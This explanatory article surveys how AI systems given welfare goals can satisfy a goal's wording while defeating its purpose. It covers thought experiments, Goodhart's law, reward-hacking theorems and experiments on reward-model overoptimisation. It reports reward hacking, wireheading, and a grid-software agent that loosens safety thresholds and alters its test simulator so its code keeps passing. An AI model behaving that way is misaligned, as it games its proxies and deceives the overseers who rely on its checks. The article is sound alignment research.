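# When an AI takes a human-welfare goal literally: failure of logic or difference in values?

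## What happens when an AI takes "make people happy" literally?

An artificial intelligence (AI) with a goal that concerns human welfare may satisfy the goal's wording but defeat its purpose. Writers on AI have worried about this since at least the 1980s, mostly through thought experiments. In one of the best known, engineers program an all-powerful computer only to maximise human pleasure. They have in mind better medicine, longer holidays and more good company. The computer instead connects every person on Earth to a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical that popular writing equates with pleasure, because this meets the goal without improving anyone's life. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the case in a 2012 *New Yorker* article, writing that such a computer "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes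 this line at the start of its argument against all such thought experiments.

The stated goal is the objective the engineers gave the system, here "maximise human pleasure". The intended goal is what they wanted that objective to achieve, presumably lives that go well and feel good to the people living them. The drip is a literal reading because it satisfies the stated goal but defeats the intended one.

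An AI needs no malice to produce these outcomes. Genies in fiction often cheat the wisher on purpose, to prove a point about rash wishes. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for an online reading group, distinguishes this from the problem with machines, in which the agent does exactly what the goal requires and violates unspoken wishes as a side effect. The guide traces the idea back to King Midas and, for machines, to the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*.

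### Smiles, electrodes and jars

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) coined the term "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence* for an AI satisfying its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) illustrates the difference with a machine that maximises paperclips and mines ore only as raw material for them.

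Bostrom's main example, which John Danaher retraces in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), proceeds in steps. Programmers give a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, the final goal of making people smile. They expect it to tell jokes, but it freezes everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile because that is more efficient. More careful programmers would foresee this and change the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The AI then stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Since smiles were only a measurable proxy for what the programmers wanted, they might change the goal to "make us happy". The AI then implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them on a permanent loop of bliss.

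That last step differs from the others because what the AI has got wrong is much less obvious. Nobody thinks that a smile is happiness, so anyone who hears about the frozen faces can blame the proxy. But the programmers themselves would describe their goal as "make us happy", and the electrodes do produce something that many people would call happiness, or at least pleasure.

Danaher is unsure how seriously to take such possibilities. He writes for the IEET that they may or may not become probable once an AI is advanced enough. The same caution applies to every case of this kind. They are all arguments about what would happen if a machine had certain powers and a certain goal, rather than reports of something a machine did.

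The word "intentions" is also imprecise. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* adds two examples, an AI that reduces maternal mortality by sterilising all men and one that improves schoolchildren's grades by giving them the answers to the next test, and then asks what these solutions violate. People use AI largely because it finds methods they had not thought of, and they can't intend a method they haven't thought of. When AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, its 37th move in the second game surprised even its makers. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. The makers did not intend the move, but it was no failure, because they did intend to win at Go by the rules. An AI has therefore taken a goal too literally only if the result defeats what people wanted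 to achieve, and a surprising method is not enough to show that.

Luke Muehlhauser gives another variant in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the 2013 text, which Loosemore quotes, a superintelligence whose goal is to maximise human happiness could build and maintain a utopia that caters to "the complex and nuanced whims of current human neurology", or it could rewire human neurology so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. It may well find the rewiring easier. Unlike the electrodes, which add pleasure to brains as they are, the rewiring changes what makes a brain happy.

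A machine that compares projects in this way is an optimiser: it searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some objective. In the usual formal picture the objective is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number U(w) to every way the world might be, w. The machine cannot be certain which world its action will bring about, so it ranks each action *a* by expected utility,

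EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w),

that is, by the utility of each possible world times the probability that the action leads to it, summed over all the worlds. For a programmer who cares about happiness, Bostrom explains, U should rise in proportion to the amount of happiness a world contains. Suppose that a utopia and a planet of contented people in jars contain the same amount. U is then equal for both, and the jars win if the machine is more likely to succeed with them. The formula has no further term for what anyone would think of the result.

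### A galaxy of smiling faces

The oldest of the modern cases began as a safety proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted machines to love people. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because laws are ambiguous and he feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving machines emotions to guide their learning instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate values, so that people's happiness positively reinforces a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness negatively reinforces it.

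Hibbard warned that using a single number such as average human happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, since each death would raise the average. His model was instead a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw a different loophole. A network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence that got its values from that network might then cover the galaxy in molecular smiley faces. Hibbard found this absurd, since a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person.

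In *Magical Categories*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that training examples alone do not determine which category an AI learns. He describes an AI trained on three smiles labelled positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative, which years later meets a molecular smiley face. One way to extend the category groups the new object with the smiles, another groups it with the cats and boats, and both fit every training example perfectly. There are also far more ways to draw the line than there are things to sort. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side can take 2^65,536 forms, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide such images into smiles and everything else. Which one the AI adopts depends on how it generalises, and that may not match what its teachers had in mind. A person rejects the molecular smiley at once, but on Yudkowsky's account they do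 so by consulting a large stock of values that were never in the training data.

He illustrates the point with a story he does not vouch for. Army researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passed their tests, including on photographs it had not seen in training. It then failed at the Pentagon. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

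The essay makes a further argument that holds even if Hibbard is right about recognition. Suppose the AI acquires a flawless concept of a human smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work well. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire a face into a permanent smile and start making copies. Better recognition helps prevent the molecular smileys but not this outcome, because these would be real human smiles. The flaw is the choice of smiles as a proxy for happiness. According to *Magical Categories*, Hibbard revised the plan in 2004 so that human expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could then mass-produce things that resemble agreeing programmers.

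### The Golem Genie

In the cases so far, someone picks one goal and regrets it. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) ask whether any current moral theory would do better. They imagine an unstoppable genie that announces it will return in fifty years. Whoever it visits must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If nothing is ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone offers it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told, for example polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

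Two properties, superpower and literalness, make the genie dangerous. Superpower means that it can reshape reality, and will therefore reach its goals by efficient methods that people don't expect. Literalness means that it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and so acts against what feels to people like common sense. The danger requires both properties, because a weak machine that took requests literally would do only minor damage, such as ruining a dish, while a powerful one that understood and followed the unspoken part of a request might do no harm.

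Muehlhauser and Helm then work through the candidates:

- Hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that pleasure is what ought to be maximised, leads the genie to fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience. Present-day humans need not appear in it at all.
- If the goal concerns human pleasure, and the programmers define that by its neurobiology, the details change. On the research Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations. A machine could apply the maximum gloss to every sensation, or restructure brains to apply it to one that is easy to arrange, such as lying motionless on the ground.
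- If the goal is to satisfy human desires, the machine has to deal with the fact that people's preferences are incoherent and that one person's often conflict with another's. It may get a higher score by rewiring everybody to want only to lie on the ground.
- If the goal is to minimise human suffering, painlessly killing all humans achieves it.

So redefining welfare changes the literal reading but does not remove it. Muehlhauser and Helm call the cases intuition pumps, meaning thought experiments that draw out a reaction, in this case that pleasure is not the only thing people value. They do not claim to know what such a machine would do. They end by recommending theories based on ideal preferences as a promising direction for goals of this type.

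### Two meanings of "wireheading"

People who discuss these cases often call the use of electrodes "wireheading". They use the same word for something an AI might do to itself, so the two are easy to confuse.

Many AI systems learn to increase a reward signal, a number that goes up when they do well. A system that could control how this number is produced could set it to the maximum and skip the work. Bostrom describes an AI that seizes its own reward circuit, and Danaher, in the IEET commentary, compares it to a junkie who puts great ingenuity into the next fix. A cruder method needs no access to the circuit. Petersen notes that a machine rewarded for camera images of a big pile of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs of one. He thinks several reward signals through different senses might be harder to fool, though he grants that this helps less against a system that can redesign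 itself.

An AI that puts electrodes in people's brains is still pursuing a goal about people, so it needs them alive and stimulated. An AI that has taken over its own reward signal has no use for anyone's happiness, and people matter to it only as possible sources of interference or materials. Muehlhauser and Helm set the second kind of AI aside in a footnote because they are discussing an AI whose utility function values states of the world rather than a signal.

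Hibbard's machine could fail in two closely related ways. It receives reinforcement when its recognition system detects happiness, so it could freeze people's faces, which is a literal reading of a welfare goal, or feed the system a film of happy faces, which has nothing to do with welfare. "Direct reward stimulation" is an unambiguous name for acting on people's brains to produce pleasure or its signals without improving their lives.

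### Where the goal is stated

An AI can be told to make people happy in at least three ways. People can write the goal in code by hand, express it as a reward during training, or give it as an instruction to a model that has already been trained.

In most of the older stories, the AI's goal is written in code. Bostrom points out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer who wants to use one must define it. Paraphrasing it in other human concepts is not enough, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Even paperclips are hard to define this precisely. Petersen asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. A machine given a goal in this form has only the definition to follow, and no English sentence to interpret generously or ungenerously.

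Hibbard's plan states the goal as a training reward, so the designers set up a score instead of defining happiness, and the system learns whatever raises that score. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) describes reinforcement learning, the general method, as separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. The designers still have to decide what earns the score. For "make us smile", Wolf-Brenner lists several such decisions: what counts as a smile, whether to reward the number, length or intensity of smiles, and who "us" is, since a careless answer could produce many smiling corpses. A reward also leaves open what the trained system will pursue. According to Petersen, Bostrom thinks the reward signal is in effect a reinforcement learner's final goal, but a system might also come out of training with some other aim that happened to go along with high scores.

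Most people now give an AI a goal by typing a request to a chatbot in ordinary language. The trained model has to interpret the request with whatever grasp of human purposes it picked up in training. The older thought experiments hardly touch on this. Even the Golem Genie, which takes its orders from a person, recognises only precise specifications, so it behaves more like code. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* did consider a machine told in English to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argued that if the machine cannot understand the second half of that request, there is no reason to think it understands "make ten paperclips" either, but conceded that an AI's original goals do not come in English. If a machine runs on definitions in code, its grasp of English may have no bearing on what it pursues.

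### Four views of the failure

Writers who accept roughly the same descriptions of the drip, the electrodes and the jars disagree about what kind of failure they describe.

On the reasoning-error view, the literal reading is a mistake in inference that a highly intelligent system would not make. Loosemore argues that a machine that knows its own reasoning is fallible would contradict itself if it continued with the dopamine drip while its programmers protested.

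Others hold the goal-difference view, that the AI reasons correctly but towards something other than what people intended. In a passage quoted in the IEET commentary, Bostrom says that the AI may understand what the programmers meant, but that it would care about their meaning only as a means to its own final goal.

On the specification-limit view, the problem arises earlier, in trying to write the goal down, because no fixed written objective can capture what people mean by welfare. Muehlhauser and Helm review the long record of counterexamples to moral theories, which is part of the case for this view.

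According to the welfare-disagreement view, some of these cases reflect people's disagreement about what welfare is. The essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* is a reply to people who want a superintelligence to simply maximise pleasure. Someone with that view could regard a drip that worked as a success.

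## Why does optimisation favour the literal reading?

People choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the situations they know. Among ordinary human lives, for example, those with more pleasure tend to be better. An optimiser compares many more options, including some that nobody has ever tried, and picks whichever scores highest. That option often lies far outside the familiar range, because providing anything the proxy leaves out uses resources that could have raised the score.

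This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern form of the law to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and the idea to earlier work by Donald Campbell and to Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on monetary policy. The law applies to people as well as machines. Some universities, for example, have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective in the rankings.

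### Ten units of effort

A small example shows how the loss comes about. Suppose an AI has ten units of effort to divide between people's pleasure, p, and their autonomy, a, meaning their control over their own lives. So p + a = 10. True welfare is

W = ln p + ln a,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With logarithms, each further unit of a good adds less than the one before, and a life with almost none of either good is very bad. The stated goal mentions only pleasure: maximise ln p.

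| Pleasure p | Autonomy a | Stated goal ln p | Welfare W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.39 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.79 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | -2.30 |

Up to p = 5, the two right-hand columns rise together. Designers who had only seen splits in that range would have no evidence of a problem, because the proxy ranks every option there correctly. Beyond p = 5, welfare falls while the stated goal keeps rising. Shifting a little effort from autonomy to pleasure changes welfare at the rate 1/p − 1/a, which is zero when p equals a and negative from then on. The same shift changes the stated goal at the rate 1/p, which is always positive, so the optimiser never reaches a point where stopping scores better than continuing. Between p = 5 and p = 9.99, the stated goal rises from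 1.61 to 2.30, and welfare falls from 3.22 to −2.30.

Most of the damage comes at the very end of the optimisation. Going from p = 5 to p = 6 reduces welfare by only about 0.04. Going from p = 9 to p = 9.99 adds 0.10 to the stated goal but reduces welfare by 4.50. An optimiser that stopped early would do almost no harm here, while a thorough one with the same goal would be disastrous.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. The budget is fixed, so more pleasure means less autonomy. Even with a budget of 1,000 units, welfare is only 2.30 if autonomy still gets 0.01, which is worse than an even split of ten. The formula also uses logarithms, so no amount of pleasure can make up for a complete loss of autonomy. If welfare were simply p + a, every split would give ten and ignoring autonomy would not reduce welfare. The example also lets autonomy fall almost to zero. If some law or physical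 limit kept it at 1 or above, welfare could not drop below 2.20, however strongly the AI favoured pleasure. Finally, the example assumes that autonomy belongs in the formula, which someone who thinks that only pleasure matters would deny.

### What happens to omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot's goal includes only some of them. A resource constraint prevents all the attributes from increasing at once, and each has a minimum value.

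Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's optimisation settles into a final state, every attribute the goal doesn't mention is at its minimum in that state. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the goal does mention, and score higher, so the state would not be final. They point out that this result is unsurprising and need not be bad, since life with the unmentioned attributes at their minimum might be tolerable.

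The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that a big enough push in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. The floor of an unmentioned attribute must also be low enough. Under these conditions, optimisation eventually drives utility arbitrarily low, whichever attributes the goal mentions and whatever algorithm the robot uses. Conversely, where compactness fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete goal to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The worked example meets the conditions if we treat its attributes as ln p and ln a, because ln a has no floor.

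Diminishing returns usually explain why the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Their proof assumes that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that each extra unit of an attribute takes at least some fixed positive amount of resources. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the goal, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this goal, overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes the designers might have picked.

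The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so designers can't use it to predict how long the good phase will last. The phase could be long if the robot is weak or the omitted attributes are hard to convert into anything the goal rewards.

A proxy reward can go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal, as well as by leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay at an instrumental goal or move on to a terminal goal worth a large reward, M, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the instrumental goal, the agent gets a higher average reward by never moving on. In the paper's example, staying earns it an average of M/20. Similarly, if designers rewarded an AI for people's recovery and, slightly, for each therapy session, it might do best by keeping everybody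 in therapy.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Designers might still hope for a proxy that is incomplete but harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this hope an exact form and show how rarely it comes true. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward a policy π can expect. Two reward functions are "hackable" relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

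J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise one reward and lower the other. If no such switch exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice that scores higher on it is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two more. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that counts all rooms equally is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and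 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

Their main theorem concerns policies that may choose at random, so that any policy can be changed gradually into another. If the set of available policies contains an open region, meaning one with room to move in every direction, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them scores all policies equally. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function is like a slope with the same tilt everywhere. If two slopes tilt in different directions, some small step goes up one and down the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because those still form an open region.

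Restricting the AI to a finite set of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy exists for any such set, provided the policies don't all behave alike. In the worked example, the goal ln p would be safe if the AI could choose only among p = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Adding p = 9 makes the goal hackable, because 9 scores higher than 5 on the stated goal but lower on welfare.

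Skalse and colleagues say that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts any disagreement between the two rewards, however unlikely the optimiser is to encounter it. They grant that a dishwashing robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, yet that possibility is enough to make its reward hackable. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorems also cover only finite environments in which the reward depends on the current situation and action.

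*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more lenient definition of a hackable proxy, due to Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice, and it is hackable only if fully optimising it leaves people worse off than that policy would. The goal ln p is hackable by this definition as well. If current practice keeps p between 1 and 5, pleasure and welfare are well correlated, but fully optimising ln p still leaves welfare below any level that current practice provides.

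### Why patches select the next failure

When designers notice a bad outcome, they can rule it out, as Bostrom's programmers did each time they reworded their goal. But the optimiser then takes the next-highest-scoring option, which usually scores highly because the goal still leaves out the same thing.

Adding the missing attribute is a better repair, and it succeeds completely in the worked example, where true welfare is ln p + ln a. But suppose welfare also includes friendship, f, so that W = ln p + ln a + ln f, and ten units have to cover all three. An even split gives welfare of 3.61. An AI with the repaired goal will divide nearly everything between pleasure and autonomy, because that goal still omits friendship. When friendship is down to 0.01, welfare is -1.39.

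Whether patching a goal works depends on how many omissions it has and how much harm each does before anyone notices. If people value three things and the goal names one, designers will be finished after two repairs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) accepts that designers can usually patch any failure once they identify it, but argues that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Its example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent's goal rewards few outages and good results on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The operators could have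 forbidden either one if they had thought of it.

Marklund and colleagues also try to measure the size of the task. They prove a lower bound on how much information about their real preferences designers must supply if a highly capable agent is to stay above a chosen level of safety. The bound is

information ≥ (1/q) × D.

Here q is the average chance that a capable agent, if it tried, could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. D grows as good outcomes become rarer among those the agent might aim at. The factor 1/q appears because a single safe outcome described by designers may be unattainable, so they need a long list of alternatives. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

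That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If the safety level is 0.5 on their scale, an unrelated goal achieves 0.001, and q is one in a million, the formula gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than one in a million. The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is unrelated to the value of any other. This isn't true of people's values, since someone who objects to one design of electrode will object to a slightly different one. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes that share a value, but they still treat the clusters as independent of one another and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The claim that patches will always run out is therefore plausible for complicated settings but unproven.

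The same problem arises when people inspect the outcomes themselves. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes people searching through possible futures and choosing the one that looks best to them. They are likely to choose what the essay calls a "marketing world", one that is excellent at seeming good. A world of puppets can put on whatever display scores best, so it can look better than a good world, where people are busy living and do not go around announcing that they are happy. If designers add a summary measure, an automated check and a brief look by a person, the search will favour worlds that get past all three, because each check becomes part of the target.

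### Over-optimising a learned reward model

Developers of language models usually train a reward model on people's choices between two answers, rather than write down a formula like ln p. The reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developers then optimise the language model against these predictions. Researchers have measured what happens as optimisation against this proxy gets stronger.

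Gao and colleagues needed to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and asking people would have cost too much. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used its labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised against these in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers. They measured the strength of optimisation with d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the optimised system's answers have moved from those of the original.

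For best-of-n the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score climbs, peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β, while the proxy score continues to rise. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues settled on the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A language model of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same d as one of 1.2 billion. That counts somewhat against the idea that bigger models automatically over-optimise more, although two sizes are not many.

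Why the gold score falls is a separate matter. Gao and colleagues discuss four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

- In the regressional case the proxy equals the truth plus random noise, so picking high scores partly means picking lucky noise. If truth and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, about half of any gain in the proxy is real. The true score still rises, only more slowly.
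- In the extremal case the link between proxy and truth breaks down outside the range where the proxy was learned. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true until answers become very long.
- In the causal case the proxy and the truth share a cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- In the adversarial case the system actively manipulates the proxy.

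Simple noise cannot explain a falling score, and Gao and colleagues expect that the extremal mechanism is the main cause. Bostrom's electrodes also fit this mechanism, since pleasure is a fair guide to how well a life is going within the range of lives people have actually led. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that symptoms alone cannot identify which of the four mechanisms is at work, so the attribution is tentative. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to show the adversarial mechanism, and cautioned that their curves might no longer hold for systems capable of it.

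Later studies have found the same pattern in other training methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. The decline can begin before the model has gone through the training data once.

How far developers can safely optimise depends on how much preference data they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a rule for this, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

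√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Optimising beyond about log M brings no further real improvement and risks making things worse.

They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts, they picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. With clean labels, the rule accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the best gold score across amounts of data. With noise that changed a third of the labels, it still accounted for about 95%. The returns to data are poor, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, by only about 40%.

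Both experiments use another model's score as the truth, so they provide little evidence about the gap between what people mark as better and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their curves would not show a failure like that, because the gold score itself would be wrong. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak by looking at the gold score, which real developers cannot do.

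### Stopping before the extreme

If thorough optimisation causes the harm, one natural fix is to optimise less. In the worked example, an AI that starts at p = 2 and stops anywhere between 2 and 8 leaves people better off. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information designers supply, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation does better than an agent that knows nothing. The proof requires only that, among the best policies for an agent that knows nothing, some sometimes turn out better than others. It shows that a good stopping point exists, but not where it is.

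The point where the gold score peaks is hard to find because the proxy score keeps rising smoothly past it. A common method is to penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original behaviour, although they suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

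Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other kinds of limit. A robot can safely optimise the attributes its goal mentions if it leaves every other attribute exactly as it was, but somebody then has to keep it from disturbing a long and partly unknown list of things. Alternatively, people can keep revising the goal so that it always mentions what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with their revisions.

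In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the AI starts with a range of actions that people already regard as fairly safe, ranks them by the stated goal and picks at random from, say, the best tenth. No action can then become more than ten times as likely as it was in the original range, so the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster rises to at most one in 100,000. Whether this helps depends on the range. If it consists of splits between p = 1 and p = 6, all equally likely, the best tenth runs from 5.5 to 6, and average welfare rises from 3.00 across the whole range to 3.20 in the best tenth. If it covers every split from 0 to 10, the best tenth runs from 9 to 10, and the average drops from 2.61 to 1.25.

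*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* likewise recommends choosing at random among futures that people find acceptable, or taking the first acceptable one. A thousand random futures are very unlikely to include a marketing world, but they are just as unlikely to include a good one, and the essay's guess is that finding a good one would take at least a trillion. It suggests searching only the consequences of realistic decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices produce about 33 million futures, few enough to make a marketing world improbable, provided that none of the choices releases an AI that is trying to please the inspectors.

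A more basic objection is that real systems do not maximise anything. Training stops early and produces mediocre solutions, and a neural network may have habits without having an objective. This is a fair criticism of arguments that go straight from a stated goal to its most extreme fulfilment, because a system that only gets to p = 6 does hardly any harm. It is a weaker objection to the mechanism itself. Skalse and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that a system reaches the best policy. They use "optimising" to mean any search that tends to move towards higher scores, and a hackable proxy can send such a search in the wrong direction at any stage. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers a model could already give, and the gold score falls there too.

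Imperfect training may also improve suddenly. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that began turning cartwheels under a better training method and outperformed earlier versions by so much that it broke the simulator. They also report that Alexander Pan and colleagues trained ordinary systems on deliberately flawed rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

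## Is literal optimisation of a welfare goal outer misalignment?

Engineers who want an AI to make people happy can fail in two ways. They may give it an objective that does not express what they want, which researchers call outer misalignment, or they may train it on a sound objective and get a system that pursues something else, which researchers call inner misalignment. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading*, an introductory article, describes an AI that pumps people full of heroin because its goal is to make them happy. The article classifies this case, which closely resembles the dopamine drip, as outer misalignment. That is the usual classification, and it is right for a machine that maximises a formula its engineers wrote. It is less certain for a system that learned from rewards, and it does not carry over directly to a chatbot that somebody has asked to make people happy.

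### Where the distinction comes from

The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A training algorithm searches for good network parameters by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction improves the score on some objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. The resulting network may run a search of its own, for instance by comparing plans before it acts. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to compare plans its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion produced good scores during training.

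The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes. Every door in its training mazes is red, so an agent that learned to look for doors would get the same reward as one that learned to look for red things, and training would not favour either. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the first agent would go to the doors and the second to the red objects.

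Once training ends, the agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective. Likewise, an AI trained with a reward for human pleasure later decides what to do with people based on whatever goal or habits training left in the network, not on the reward itself. Inner alignment originally concerned only networks that perform search, but later writers often use the term for any trained system that competently pursues something other than its training objective.

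### Judging an objective by its optimum

An objective is a formula, so it is hard to say what it means for one to be aligned with an intention. In a later post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger offered a more exact test. An objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. A model is intent aligned, roughly, if it could perfectly pursue the goal it appears to have without doing anything that people would judge bad or dangerous.

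Hubinger applies the test to an AI that developers train to maximise paperclips and classifies the failure as outer misalignment, because maximising paperclips would be a bad objective however much data the AI had. "Maximise human pleasure" fails in the same way, since more experience would only confirm that the drip produces more pleasure than holidays do. The drip became a standard example because the usual explanations for a system's misbehaviour, such as too little training or poor planning, do not apply to it.

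The word "all" makes the test strict. If the utopia and the planet of people in jars both get the highest possible score, a model that builds either one is optimal, so the objective fails the test.

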